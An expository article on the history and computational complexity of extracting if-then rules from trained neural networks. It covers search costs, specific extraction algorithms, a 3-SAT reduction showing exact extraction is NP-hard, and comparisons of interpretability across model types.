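# Computational Limits on Extracting Rules from Neural Networks

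## What it meant to extract rules from a neural network

Rule extraction means producing symbolic rules that describe what a trained neural network computes. The rules take a readable if-then form, such as "if the patient has symptom A but not symptom B, then the diagnosis is C." Researchers took up the task in the late 1980s. On some problems, neural networks were predicting better than the symbolic learning programs of the day, but users could not tell from the numbers in a trained network why it gave a particular answer. A short list of rules would let them keep the accuracy and also explain the answers.

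Work on rule extraction ran through the 1990s and met three limits. The time needed to search for rules grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Researchers proved that exact extraction is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can work for every network unless P = NP. The extracted rule sets were also often too long to read. The work had lost its prominence by the 2000s, though it is unclear how much of that was due to these limits and how much to changing fashions in machine learning.

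### Units and weights

A feedforward neural network consists of layers of units joined by weighted connections. The input units hold the features of a case, for instance 1 for "has a fever" and 0 for "has no fever". Every later unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, sums the products, and adds its own constant, called the bias. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the total exceeds zero and 0 otherwise. Values pass forward from layer to layer to the output units, which hold the network's answer.

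Training means gradually adjusting the weights and biases to reduce the error on a set of examples. The usual algorithm, backpropagation, requires smooth functions, so most networks in practice used an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 instead of the sharp threshold. The user then applied a cut-off, such as 0.5, to the output.

The units between input and output are called hidden units. A network without them can only separate the cases it accepts from the cases it rejects with a straight boundary (a line, a plane or the equivalent in higher dimensions), so it cannot represent even a rule as simple as "exactly one of these two features is present". Hidden units compute intermediate features, and the output unit draws its boundary based on those features.

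Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), surveys the early methods and gives several reasons why a trained network's weights are hard to interpret. A typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands of them. The effect of one feature can depend on the values of others, so nobody can judge a weight in isolation. Hidden units also need not correspond to recognizable features, because training often spreads a meaningful feature across many hidden units and gives each unit a part in representing many features.

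Even a small table of weights from a network without hidden units takes work to interpret. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, trained a network to diagnose faults in an imaginary lemonade factory from eight instrument readings. With nine possible diagnoses, the trained network consists of 81 integers, including the biases. Gallant points out that it will diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges read normal, if the other readings fit the pattern. This is sensible because he assumed that those two gauges misread 15% and 25% of the time. A reader has to add up the rows of the table to discover this behaviour, since no single entry shows it.

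### A worked example with five inputs

Craven's thesis illustrates the task with a single threshold unit that has five Boolean inputs, x1 to x5. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9, so the unit outputs 1 exactly when

6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 − 9 > 0.

A conjunctive rule joins literals by "and", where a literal is a feature or its negation. The rule is valid if its conditions guarantee the output whatever the remaining inputs are. One candidate is "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then the output is 1". Setting x1 and x2 to 1 and x5 to 0 gives 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. Of the remaining inputs, x3 can add 4 and x4 has a weight of zero, so the total is either 1 or 5. The unit outputs 1 in both cases, so the rule is valid. (The thesis gives 6 as the most that x3 and x4 can add. The weights give 4, but the conclusion is the same.)

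A valid rule can include unnecessary conditions, as "If x1 and x2 and x3 and x4 and not x5" does. A rule is maximally general if it is valid and removing any one of its conditions would make it invalid. Logicians call the combined conditions of such a rule a prime implicant. The unit has exactly three maximally general rules. We can check them by setting every input a rule leaves open to the value that lowers the sum most, 0 where the weight is positive and 1 where it is negative, and seeing whether the sum stays above zero.

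| Conditions of the rule | Lowest possible sum | Lowest possible sum after dropping one condition |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 6 + 4 + 4 − 4 − 9 = 1 | without x1: −5; without x2: −3; without x3: −3 |
| x1, x2, not x5 | 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 | without x1: −5; without x2: −3; without not-x5: −3 |
| x1, x3, not x5 | 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 | without x1: −5; without x3: −3; without not-x5: −3 |

There are no others. With x1 off, the sum is at most 4 + 4 − 9 = −1, so every valid rule must contain x1. With x1 on, the sum is −3, plus 4 if x2 is on, plus 4 if x3 is on, minus 4 if x5 is on. It exceeds zero exactly when at least two of the conditions "x2", "x3" and "not x5" hold. There are three ways to choose two of these conditions, one for each row of the table.

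The three rules joined by "or" form an expression in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an "or" of conjunctions. The same function can be written more briefly as x1, and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}. The second half is an M-of-N rule, which fires when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, came to such rules by noticing this kind of repetition. In one of their examples, four conjunctive rules for a conclusion A reduce to "3 of {B, C, D, not E}".

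### Opening the network or questioning it

Craven's unit receives its inputs directly. In a network with hidden units, an extraction method can either analyze the network piece by piece or treat it as a black box. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) gave these two approaches their usual names.

A decompositional method extracts rules for each unit from its weights, then combines them. Suppose the output is 1 if any of three hidden units is on, and the rules for the hidden units are "x1 and x2", "x2 and x3 and x4", and "x5". Substituting these into the rule for the output gives three conjunctive rules that involve only the inputs. The procedure assumes that each hidden unit is either on or off. Craven objects that hidden units in trained networks often use the values in between.

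A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box. It feeds in inputs, records the outputs, and learns rules from the pairs, much as it would from any other data. It needs no assumptions about hidden units, but its rules depend on which inputs it tried.

When rules only approximate a network, fidelity measures how close they come. It is the share of inputs in a given sample on which the rules and the network agree. In the five-input example, the unit outputs 1 on 8 of the 32 possible inputs. Without the rule "x1, x2, x3", the other two rules still cover six of those eight. They miss only the two inputs in which x1, x2, x3 and x5 are all on, so their fidelity over all 32 inputs is 30/32, or about 94%. On a test sample that contains neither of those two inputs, it is 100%. An empty rule set, which always outputs 0, has a fidelity of 75% over all 32. Exact extraction requires agreement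 on every possible input, which high fidelity on a sample does not establish.

Fidelity is also different from accuracy, the share of cases on which the rules give the true answer. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, points out that the two can conflict, because when the network gets a case wrong, the rules can't match both its answer and the true one. In his view, researchers had confused two goals. Someone who wants an accurate and readable model should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy. The limits on exact extraction mostly affect people with the second goal, since an accurate and readable model doesn't have to match the network exactly.

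### Where the idea came from

Before neural networks became popular again in the 1980s, the standard way to put expertise into a computer was the expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by human specialists. Such a program can explain its conclusions by showing the rules it used. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, who worked on the medical adviser MYCIN, argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and laypeople alike are more likely to accept a program that can do this. But getting the rules was, according to Gallant, the most difficult, time-consuming and expensive part of building an expert system, and for some problems there was no expert to ask.

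Gallant trained a network on examples and used it as the knowledge base of a system called MACIE. MACIE justified its conclusions with if-then rules even though, as Gallant notes, its knowledge base contained none. In a small example from the 1987 paper, three conclusions compete, and the one with the highest weighted sum wins. The input V2 is true, while V1 and V3 are unknown and count as zero until their values are known. The sum for conclusion G3 is 4 and the sum for G2 is −3, a gap of 7. Learning V1 and V3 could change that gap by at most 2, so G2 cannot win. "If V2, then not G2" is therefore a valid rule in the sense used above, and the program can offer it as a reason.

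Zhou traces research on rule extraction to the 1988 version of Gallant's routine. Saito and Nakano (1988), in *Medical diagnostic expert system based on PDP model*, trained a multilayer network on the records of only 300 patients, and it diagnosed almost as well as a symbolic expert system. They extracted symbolic knowledge from the network, compared it with what doctors knew, and proposed a way to use extracted rules to confirm diagnoses.

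MACIE had to justify one conclusion at a time, and one valid rule is enough for that. Later authors mostly wanted the whole network in readable form, which is a much larger task. Towell and Shavlik argued that it is hard to trust a network with real-world problems if its decisions can't be understood. They compared a trained network to Fermat's note about his last theorem, in which he announced a wonderful discovery without saying what it was. Craven added that readable rules could help scientific discovery, since a network may have picked up a relationship in the data that no one had noticed. They could also help specialists repair a roughly correct theory by showing what training has changed. By 1995 Andrews and colleagues were warning that networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation.

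All these hopes depend on the rules being few and simple enough to read. Craven quotes the machine-learning researcher Ryszard Michalski, who demanded in 1983 that the components of a learned description be comprehensible as single "chunks" of information.

### Time, hardness and length

Five inputs have 32 possible settings, and each further input doubles the number, so the growth is exponential. At a billion settings a second, a computer needs about 13 days to run through all the settings of 50 inputs and more than 36 years for 60. Polynomial growth is far slower. The square of the number of inputs, for example, rises from 2,500 for 50 inputs to 3,600 for 60. Computer scientists use the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth as a rough guide to what is feasible.

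An extraction program that takes exponential time may just be badly designed, so the slowness of the early search methods left open whether a faster program was possible. A hardness theorem addresses that question because it covers every possible program.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. "Does any input make this network output 1?" is in NP, because running the network once on such an input proves the "yes". In co-NP, every "no" has a short proof that is quick to check. "Is this rule valid?" is in co-NP, because one counterexample refutes the rule. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP, which few researchers believe. The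 co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in co-NP. The standard example is deciding whether a logical formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no setting of its variables makes it true.

For a single threshold unit, the arithmetic in the table above is enough to check in one pass whether a rule is valid. This doesn't work with hidden units, because an open input may push one hidden unit up and another down. The input then has no obvious worst value, and a checker may have to try combinations. Hardness results also describe only the worst case, and the networks people actually train may not be among the hard ones.

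"NP-hard" does not mean "needs exponential time", though people often confuse the two. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a separate conjecture that satisfiability needs exponential time in the worst case, and it is false, as Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. An AI system at OpenAI produced the refutation, which the company released in October 2026. The result does not show that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* It also has no practical bearing on rule extraction. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

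The length of the extracted rules is separate from the difficulty of finding them. Towell and Shavlik already distinguished "combinatorial" from "presentation" problems in the methods of their day, and either kind can occur without the other. Suppose a network of threshold units outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy a certain logical formula, and no inputs satisfy it. A single rule, that the output is always 0, then describes the network completely and exactly. But confirming that rule requires proving that the formula is unsatisfiable, which may be infeasible for a large formula.

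A single threshold unit with 20 inputs, every weight equal to 1 and a bias of −9.5 outputs 1 when at least ten inputs are on. Every choice of ten inputs gives a rule, so the rules are easy to list, but there are 184,756 of them. None is redundant, because each is the only rule that covers the case in which exactly its ten inputs are on. At fifty rules to a page, the list fills nearly 3,700 pages, and a faster computer would not shorten it. The same condition can be written in one line as an M-of-N rule, "at least 10 of the 20 inputs are on."

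## The cost of searching through combinations of inputs

Most of the early extraction programs searched through combinations of conditions, tested each one against the trained network, and kept those that guaranteed the output. *Improvements in supervised BRAINNE* (Dillon, Hossain and colleagues, 1998), which promoted a different method, described the published programs, including those of Saito and Nakano and of Towell and Shavlik, as essentially the same breadth-first search, requiring computation that grows exponentially with the number of features. The amount of computation depends on the number of candidate combinations, which can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

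### How many candidate rules there are

A conjunctive rule over n binary features can include each feature as it is, include it negated, or leave it out. This gives 3^n possible rules, including the rule with no conditions, whose output is always 1. Five features give 243 rules, and 50 give about 7.2 × 10^23. There are more rules than the 2^n possible inputs because each rule describes a block of inputs and the blocks overlap.

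A breadth-first search tests the rule with no conditions, then every rule with one condition, then every rule with two, and so on. Because it could reach "x1 and x2" from either x1 or x2, programs put the literals in a fixed order and add only later ones, so that each combination comes up once. When a rule is valid, the search can skip every longer rule that contains it. Craven notes that in most search problems, such as finding a route, a program can stop at the first solution, but an extraction program has to continue until it has found all, or nearly all, of the maximally general rules.

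For a single unit, the count drops to 2^n. An input with a positive weight can only raise the sum, so a rule for "the unit is on" never needs that input's negation. If the weight is negative, the rule never needs the plain input. Each input is therefore either in the rule, with a known sign, or left out, which gives about 1.1 × 10^15 candidates for 50 inputs.

The saving does not carry over to a whole network with hidden units, because a feature can appear both plain and negated in the network's rules. For example, the function "exactly one of x1 and x2 is present" has two maximally general rules, "x1 and not x2" and "x2 and not x1". This was a practical argument for decompositional methods, which search only one unit at a time.

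The obvious economy is a limit on the length of the rules. There are C(n,i) ways to choose which i of the n features appear in a rule, and 2^i ways to give them signs. With at most k conditions, the number of candidates is therefore

C(n,0)·2^0 + C(n,1)·2^1 + … + C(n,k)·2^k

if the signs are unknown, and C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k) if the weights fix them. (Craven's thesis prints both sums with k where i belongs.) For 50 features and at most three conditions, that is 1 + 100 + 4,900 + 156,800 = 161,801 in the general case, and 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876 for a single unit.

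| Most conditions allowed, n = 50 | Signs unknown | Signs known |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,801 | 20,876 |
| 5 | 71,646,921 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | about 12 trillion | about 13.4 billion |
| no limit | about 7.2 × 10^23 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |

A program that tests 10,000 candidates a second would test all 161,801 in 16 seconds. With a limit of five inputs it would take two hours, and with a limit of ten about 38 years, or 16 days if the signs are already known.

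For a fixed k, the count grows only polynomially with the number of features. With k = 3, going from 50 features to 100 multiplies it by about eight. But a low limit is only useful if the network has short rules. The 20-input unit described earlier, which switches on when at least ten inputs are on, has no valid rule with fewer than ten conditions. A search limited to nine conditions would test 431,910 candidates and find no rules, without revealing that there are 184,756 valid rules with exactly ten conditions.

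### Saito and Nakano's shortcuts

Saito and Nakano's 1988 method searched for rules that run directly from the inputs to the diagnosis, so the larger of the two counts applies to it. Craven describes two heuristics that kept the search manageable. The first limited the number of plain conditions and the number of negated conditions in a rule. The second restricted the search to combinations that occur in the training set. If no patient in the records had both x1 and x2, the program skipped "x1 and x2" and every longer rule containing it.

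With 300 patients, the training-set restriction is certain to exclude candidates only for rules of nine or more conditions. Each patient shows exactly one of the 2^i possible sign patterns for any given i features, so 300 patients can show at most 300 patterns. Eight features have 256 patterns and nine have 512. Real patients resemble one another, so in practice the restriction would exclude candidates for shorter rules too. It also leaves out how the network handles unfamiliar combinations, which a user might well want to know before relying on it.

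To test a candidate rule, the program ran the network twice. In the first run, it switched on only the inputs with plain conditions. In the second, it also switched on the inputs with negated conditions. If the network output the diagnosis in the first run but not the second, the program accepted the rule.

This test can accept a wrong rule. In Craven's example, the valid rule is "x1 and not x2 and not x3 and not x4", but the program allows only two negated conditions. The candidate "x1 and not x2 and not x3" passes because the network outputs yes when only x1 is on and no when x1, x2 and x3 are on. Neither run switches on x4, which would have exposed the error. With 50 features, a rule with three conditions covers 2^47 inputs, about 141 trillion, but the test includes only one of them, since its second run uses an input that the rule doesn't cover. The method therefore saved time by considering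 fewer candidates and doing less to check each one, but neither shortcut came with a guarantee.

### Searching unit by unit

Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, presented an algorithm called KT that searches the incoming weights of each unit separately. Fu gave the units a steep S-curve, so that they behaved almost like threshold units. KT limits the length of the rules, as Saito and Nakano did, and also uses the weights to cut down the search tree, as Duch notes in his lecture material *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*. It looks for confirming rules, which guarantee that a unit is on, and disconfirming rules, which guarantee that it is off. For example, the five-input unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and bias −9 is never on without x1, so "not x1" is one of its disconfirming rules. Fu applied KT successfully to the detection of wind shear with infrared sensors.

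Towell and Shavlik called these methods "subset" methods because each looks for subsets of a unit's incoming weights that are enough to switch it on. In their small example, a conclusion A has links from B, C, D and E. The links from B, C and D have equal weights, and the link from E has the negative of that weight. Suppose these weights are 2 and −2, and the weighted sum must exceed 3 to switch A on.

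1. With no conditions, the lowest possible sum is −2, so A is not guaranteed.
2. Any single condition raises the lowest sum to 0. All four fail.
3. Any two conditions raise it to 2. All six fail.
4. Any three raise it to 4. "B, C, D", "B, C, not E", "B, D, not E" and "C, D, not E" are all valid.
5. All four together raise it to 6, so "B, C, D, not E" is valid too.

The search has found five rules, but the last one adds nothing to the other four, so the program deletes it and returns four. It has checked all 16 subsets of the four links. A program that skips extensions of valid rules would have checked one fewer. With 30 links, there would be about a billion subsets.

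Towell and Shavlik did not want to control the search with a fixed limit on rule length, because a good compromise in one domain can be a bad one in another, and some problems need long rules. Judging by the specialists' initial rules, even the lowest safe limit in one of their two real-world domains could mean considering more than 100,000 sets. Their program, Subset, instead limits how many subsets it collects. For every hidden and output unit, it does the following:

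- It searches the positive weights for sets whose sum exceeds what the unit needs, and stops after a maximum number of them, βp. The search is a branch-and-bound search, which abandons a branch as soon as it is clear that nothing further along it can succeed.
- For each positive set P, it searches the negative weights for minimal sets strong enough to cancel the surplus, up to a maximum of βn.
- It invents a new term Z for that P, writes a rule "if N then Z" for each cancelling set N, and finally writes "if P and not Z, then the unit is on".

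In the example, B and C together give 4, a surplus of 1, which E's −2 can cancel. Subset therefore produces the rules "if E then Z" and "if B and C and not Z, then A". B, C and D together have a surplus of 3, which E can't cancel, so the rule for them needs no exception.

A unit can produce at most βp × (1 + βn) rules, however many inputs it has. These rules may not match the unit exactly, because the program drops any positive set beyond the maximum, and with it the cases that only that set covers. If the program drops a cancelling set, the unit's rule will fire in cases where the unit is off. Towell and Shavlik chose the two maximums to get rule sets of a reasonable size, and report that matching the network more closely generally took many more rules. They called Subset a "straw man" for comparison with their new method, which groups similar weights to shrink the search, but they also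 said that subset algorithms were the state of the art in the published literature.

### Testing rules through hidden units

Checking a candidate against a single unit takes one sum. Gallant (1993) wanted to prove that rules were valid for a whole network, as did Thrun (1995) in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. Saito and Nakano's two runs could not provide such a proof.

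Gallant's test passes intervals through the network instead of single values. It fixes the inputs in the rule and gives every other input the full range from 0 to 1. For each hidden unit, it calculates the lowest and highest activation these ranges allow, then does the same for the output unit using the hidden units' intervals. If the whole output interval lies on the correct side of the cut-off, the rule is valid. The test takes little computation and never accepts an invalid rule.

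But it can fail to confirm a valid rule. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, h1 and h2, with the usual S-curve. The total for h1 is 20x − 10, so h1 is almost fully on when x is 1 and almost fully off when x is 0. The total for h2 is 10 − 20x, so it does the opposite. The network outputs 1 if h1 + h2 − 0.5 exceeds zero. The two activations always add up to 1, so the network always outputs 1, and the most general rule has no conditions.

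With x left open, Gallant's test gives both h1 and h2 an interval from almost 0 to almost 1. These intervals do not reflect the fact that h1 and h2 are never off together, so they allow an output total as low as about −0.5, and the test does not confirm the rule. The test confirms "if x" and "if not x" separately, so a search that relies on it would return those two rules instead of the single rule that covers both.

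Thrun's validity interval analysis tries to prove a rule by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the rule's conditions hold but the network gives the opposite output. The total at each unit is a linear function of the activations in the layer below, so limits on the totals are linear constraints on those activations. Linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, can then tighten the interval of one unit at a time. For each layer of weights, a forward phase tightens the intervals in the layer above and a backward phase tightens those in the layer below. Intervals never widen, so the process converges. If the constraints become inconsistent, no input can satisfy the conditions and give the opposite output, so the rule is proved.

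In the example, the backward phase allows the analysis to confirm the rule that Gallant's test missed. If the output is 0, then h1 + h2 is at most 0.5, so neither h1 nor h2 can exceed 0.5. The limit on h1 requires x to be at most 0.5, and the limit on h2 requires x to be at least 0.5. So x is exactly 0.5 and both hidden units are at 0.5. Their sum is then 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.5, so the output cannot be 0.

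A modified network has four hidden units, all with the total 20x − 10, and outputs 1 if h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 + 0.5 exceeds zero. The four activations are always equal and cancel out, so the output is again always 1. The method tests this rule by assuming that the output is 0 and looking for a contradiction. Under that assumption, h1 could still be almost fully on if h2 is off and h3 and h4 are on. Similar combinations allow each of the other units to be on or off. The linear program therefore cannot narrow the range of any unit, and the analysis ends without a contradiction even though the rule is valid. Thrun acknowledged that the method is overly cautious and can miss correct rules because it treats the layers of weights independently. An optimizer that considered several layers at once could find more of them, but he warned that the efficient ones might also accept rules that do not describe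 the network accurately.

Four identical hidden units are an artificial case, but Craven notes that trained networks often use many hidden units to represent a smaller set of features. Units that share a feature tend to have correlated activations, which both tests ignore.

Testing rules also requires a way to generate candidate rules. Thrun describes a general-to-specific search, which starts from rules like "everything is in class C" and splits any rule it can't prove into narrower ones. With discrete features, this is the breadth-first search again. He also describes a specific-to-general search, which starts from a single case and widens its intervals as long as the rule remains provable. In an experiment with a robot arm, one position of the five joints gave a starting rule with ten bounds, an upper and a lower one for each joint angle. The search removed eight of them, leaving the rule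 that the arm won't hit the table if joint 2 is at most 90.5 degrees and joint 3 is at most 27.3 degrees.

Each test in Thrun's validity interval analysis requires many runs of linear programming. Thrun conceded that searching the rule space without knowledge of the domain could be very time-consuming, although his own experiments finished in reasonable time. Craven thought the method was perhaps the most general of those he reviewed, but that it scaled poorly because nobody had combined it with an efficient search and its rules were often too specific.

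### Sorting the weights

For a single unit, using the sizes of the weights can save more work than using their signs. In the five-input example, x1 has the largest weight. Once the search finds that x1 alone does not guarantee the output, it can skip every other single condition, because none contributes more.

Sethi and Yoo's patent *System for converting neural network to rule-based expert system using multiple-valued logic*, filed in 1997, describes a search built on this idea. In one example, a unit has weights 2, 2, −1 and −2 and switches on when its weighted sum reaches 0.5. The program first replaces x3 and x4 with their negations, which makes all the weights positive (2, 2, 1 and 2) and raises the threshold to 3.5. It then sorts the inputs from largest weight to smallest, into the order x1, x2, not x4, not x3. It goes down this list, trying each input first in the rule and then out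 of it. If the weights included so far add up to at least 3.5, it records a rule and goes no deeper. If they would fall short of 3.5 even with all the remaining weights added, it abandons the branch.

Taking x1 and x2 gives a sum of 4, so the pair forms a rule. Taking x1 without x2 leaves "not x4" to try, which also gives 4. Without "not x4", the sum can reach at most 2 + 1 = 3, so that branch cannot produce a rule. The remaining branches work the same way, and the search ends with three rules, "x1, x2", "x1, not x4" and "x2, not x4", and three branches that produce none. *A search technique for rule extraction from trained neural networks*, by Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya, describes another search that uses sorted weights for pruning.

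How much does sorting help in the worst case? According to Craven, Sethi and Yoo showed in 1994 that the number of nodes such a search visits is on the order of

2^n × √(2/(πn)).

For 50 inputs the square root is about 0.11, so sorting reduces 1.1 × 10^15 steps to about 1.3 × 10^14. A machine that does a billion steps a second then finishes in a day and a half instead of 13 days. The bound is still exponential. Going from 50 to 100 inputs lowers the square root only to about 0.08, while 2^n grows by a factor of about 10^15.

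The formula is also the usual approximation for the number of ways to choose half of n items. This is the largest number of maximally general rules a single unit can have, since no such rule may contain another. For n = 20 the formula gives about 187,000, close to the 184,756 rules of the "at least ten" unit. On the hardest units, the ordered search therefore takes roughly as many steps as there are rules, so no program that lists the rules one by one could do much better.

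Trained units can yield far fewer rules than the maximum. Sethi and Yoo trained a single unit on simulated patients to recognize lupus from 11 symptoms, and their search returned 125 rules, compared with a maximum of 462 for 11 inputs.

### What a better search can do for one unit

Counts like these describe the worst case of one search method, and researchers have since proved much better guarantees for single units. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, studied classifiers that, like a single unit, compare a weighted sum with a threshold. They showed that, given a case the classifier accepts, a program can find a shortest valid rule covering it in little more time than it takes to sort the inputs.

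The method is greedy, so it does not search over subsets of conditions. In the five-input unit, the case with x1, x2 and x3 on and x4 and x5 off has a sum of 5. Releasing a condition, so that its input may take either value, can lower the sum by 6 for x1, by 4 for x2, x3 or "not x5", and by nothing for x4. Releasing every condition could lower the sum by 18, to −13. To guarantee a sum above zero, the rule must keep conditions whose possible reductions total more than 13. Adding the largest reductions first gives totals of 6, 10 and 14, so three conditions are enough and no two would be.

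Marques-Silva and colleagues also gave a way to list all the maximally general rules for a case with polynomial delay, which means that the wait between one rule and the next never exceeds a polynomial in the number of inputs. Listing every rule can still take exponential time if there are exponentially many, but a user who wants the first hundred gets them quickly. Earlier exact algorithms for the naive Bayes classifier, a type of linear classifier, took exponential time and memory in the worst case. As far as the researchers knew, the difficulty of the task had been an open question until then, and their result showed that it was easier than the earlier algorithms suggested.

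Borowski and Choi (2023), in *On Bounding the Behavior of a Neuron*, applied the idea to a unit trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The unit had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small black-and-white image, so there were about 10^236 possible images. Their program always continues with the branch that needs the fewest further conditions, so it finds the shortest rules, which cover the most images, first. It lists rules for "on" and rules for "off", and together these limit how many images remain undecided. A comparatively small number of rules, hundreds of thousands at most on their graph, accounted for nearly all of the unit's behaviour. A plain depth-first search that took the pixels in their natural order had to go through almost the entire tree before its limits became useful. These results call for some caution because the unit was trained with a penalty that tends to set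 weights to zero, so many of the 784 pixels may have had no influence.

All of this depends on having one weight per input to sort by, so it does not carry over to networks with hidden units.

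## Proofs that exact extraction is hard

Sorting by weight does not work with hidden units. In a paper for a 1996 workshop on rule extraction in Brighton, Mostefa Golea examined whether another method could quickly extract exact rules from a whole network. According to Zhou, who called the result a salient theoretical discovery, extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and so is learning rules directly from the data without a network.

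Zhou does not say which networks or kinds of rules these cases include. The field had little theory at the time. Two years later, *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998), a review that Golea co-wrote, still listed a consistent theoretical basis as something the field needed. But for networks with one layer of hidden threshold units, there is a short proof that exact extraction is hard. It uses a standard type of argument, which may not be the one Golea used.

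### Turning a formula into a network

The proof is a reduction, meaning it translates one problem into another so that a fast method for the second would also solve the first. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of the variables makes a given logical formula true. The formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins at most three literals by "or". 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is both in NP and NP-hard.

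The network has one input for each variable and one hidden threshold unit for each clause. A plain literal gets a weight of 1 and a negated literal a weight of −1. The bias is the number of negated literals minus 0.5. For the clause "x1 or not x2 or x3", the hidden unit is therefore on when

x1 − x2 + x3 + 0.5 > 0.

The clause is false only when x1 and x3 are off and x2 is on, which makes the sum −0.5. Each true literal adds 1 to this, so otherwise the sum is at least 0.5 and the unit is on. The output unit gives each of the m hidden units a weight of 1 and has a bias of 0.5 − m. Its sum exceeds zero only if all m hidden units are on, so the network outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true.

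The translation takes a single pass through the formula, and the network stays small. A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses of three literals becomes a network with 430 hidden units, 1,720 weights and 431 biases. That size is not unusual among the 1990s networks that Craven described.

With three variables, for example, eight clauses mention all three, one for each way of choosing the signs, and each is false on exactly one of the eight possible inputs. A network with one hidden unit per clause always has one unit off, so it always outputs 0. Removing the unit for "not x1 or not x2 or not x3" and raising the output bias from −7.5 to −6.5 gives a network that outputs 1 when x1, x2 and x3 are all on and 0 otherwise.

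A program that extracts exact conjunctive rules for "output = 1" must return an empty list for the first network and "if x1 and x2 and x3, then the output is 1" for the second. In general, the list is empty exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A conjunctive rule that doesn't contradict itself covers at least one input, so a valid rule for output 1 proves that the formula is satisfiable. Anyone with a fast exact extractor could therefore decide 3-SAT quickly by checking whether the list is empty.

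### Why the length of the answer is not to blame

Exact rule lists can be enormous, as with the unit that needs 184,756 rules. No program can write such a list in polynomial time, so a proof of hardness might show only that some answers are long.

This reduction avoids that problem. Suppose a program is allowed more time when its answer is longer, say (s + L)² steps, where s is the size of the network and L is the length of the list it returns. On an unsatisfiable formula L is zero, so the program must finish within s² steps. Running it for s² steps therefore decides 3-SAT. The formula is unsatisfiable if the program has returned an empty list by then, and satisfiable if it has returned a rule or is still running. The whole procedure takes polynomial time, and the same argument works for any other polynomial time limit in s and L, so no such program exists unless P = NP.

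M-of-N rules don't help either. They can make a list much shorter, but it is easy to check whether an M-of-N rule can ever fire, so checking whether the list is empty still answers the 3-SAT question.

A program that can choose which class to describe could avoid this difficulty, because the same network has a short exact rule set for the other class, with one rule per clause. For example, the clause "x1 or not x2 or x3" gives the rule "if not x1 and x2 and not x3, then the output is 0". The program could get these rules from the hidden units and add "otherwise, the output is 1".

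Adding an input z closes the loophole. The slightly larger network outputs 1 when z is on and the formula is true, or when z is off and the formula is false. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the only maximally general rule for output 1 is "not z", and the only one for output 0 is "z". If the formula is satisfiable, both classes need further rules. A program that returns maximally general rules for either class therefore reveals whether the formula is satisfiable.

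Most networks of the 1990s used S-shaped units instead of sharp thresholds, but this makes little difference. The sum at a clause unit is always at least 0.5 from zero. Multiplying the clause units' weights and biases by 40 moves it at least 20 from zero, where the S-curve is within about two billionths of 0 or 1. The output unit, with a cut-off of 0.5, then gives the same answers as with sharp thresholds for any formula with fewer than 200 million clauses.

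### A single unit compared with a network

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) investigated whether the common belief that linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks has a mathematical counterpart. They worked out how hard it is to answer several questions about both kinds of model, and about decision trees, which test one feature at a time and branch on the result until they reach an answer. Their neural networks use ReLU units, which are common in modern networks and output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

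| Question | Decision tree | Single threshold unit | Network with hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this rule valid? | polynomial | polynomial | co-NP-complete |
| Does a valid rule with at most k conditions cover this case? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| How many of the inputs that meet these conditions give output 1? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

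Checking a rule for a single unit takes one sum, as in the five-input example, but checking one for a network can be hard. The formula construction shows this even for "always output 0", a rule with no conditions.

Finding the shortest rule for a network is probably harder still. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could get answers to NP questions instantly. So even someone with an instant rule checker would face a hard search over which conditions to keep. A maximally general rule, which need not be the shortest, would be easy to find with such a checker. Someone could start with all 50 of a case's features as conditions and go through them in turn, dropping each one if the checker confirms that the rule is still valid without it, which takes 50 calls.

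Finding the shortest rule for a case is NP-complete for a decision tree but easy for a single unit, even though people usually regard trees as the more readable model. Barceló and colleagues concluded that neither is simply more interpretable, because the comparison depends on the question being asked.

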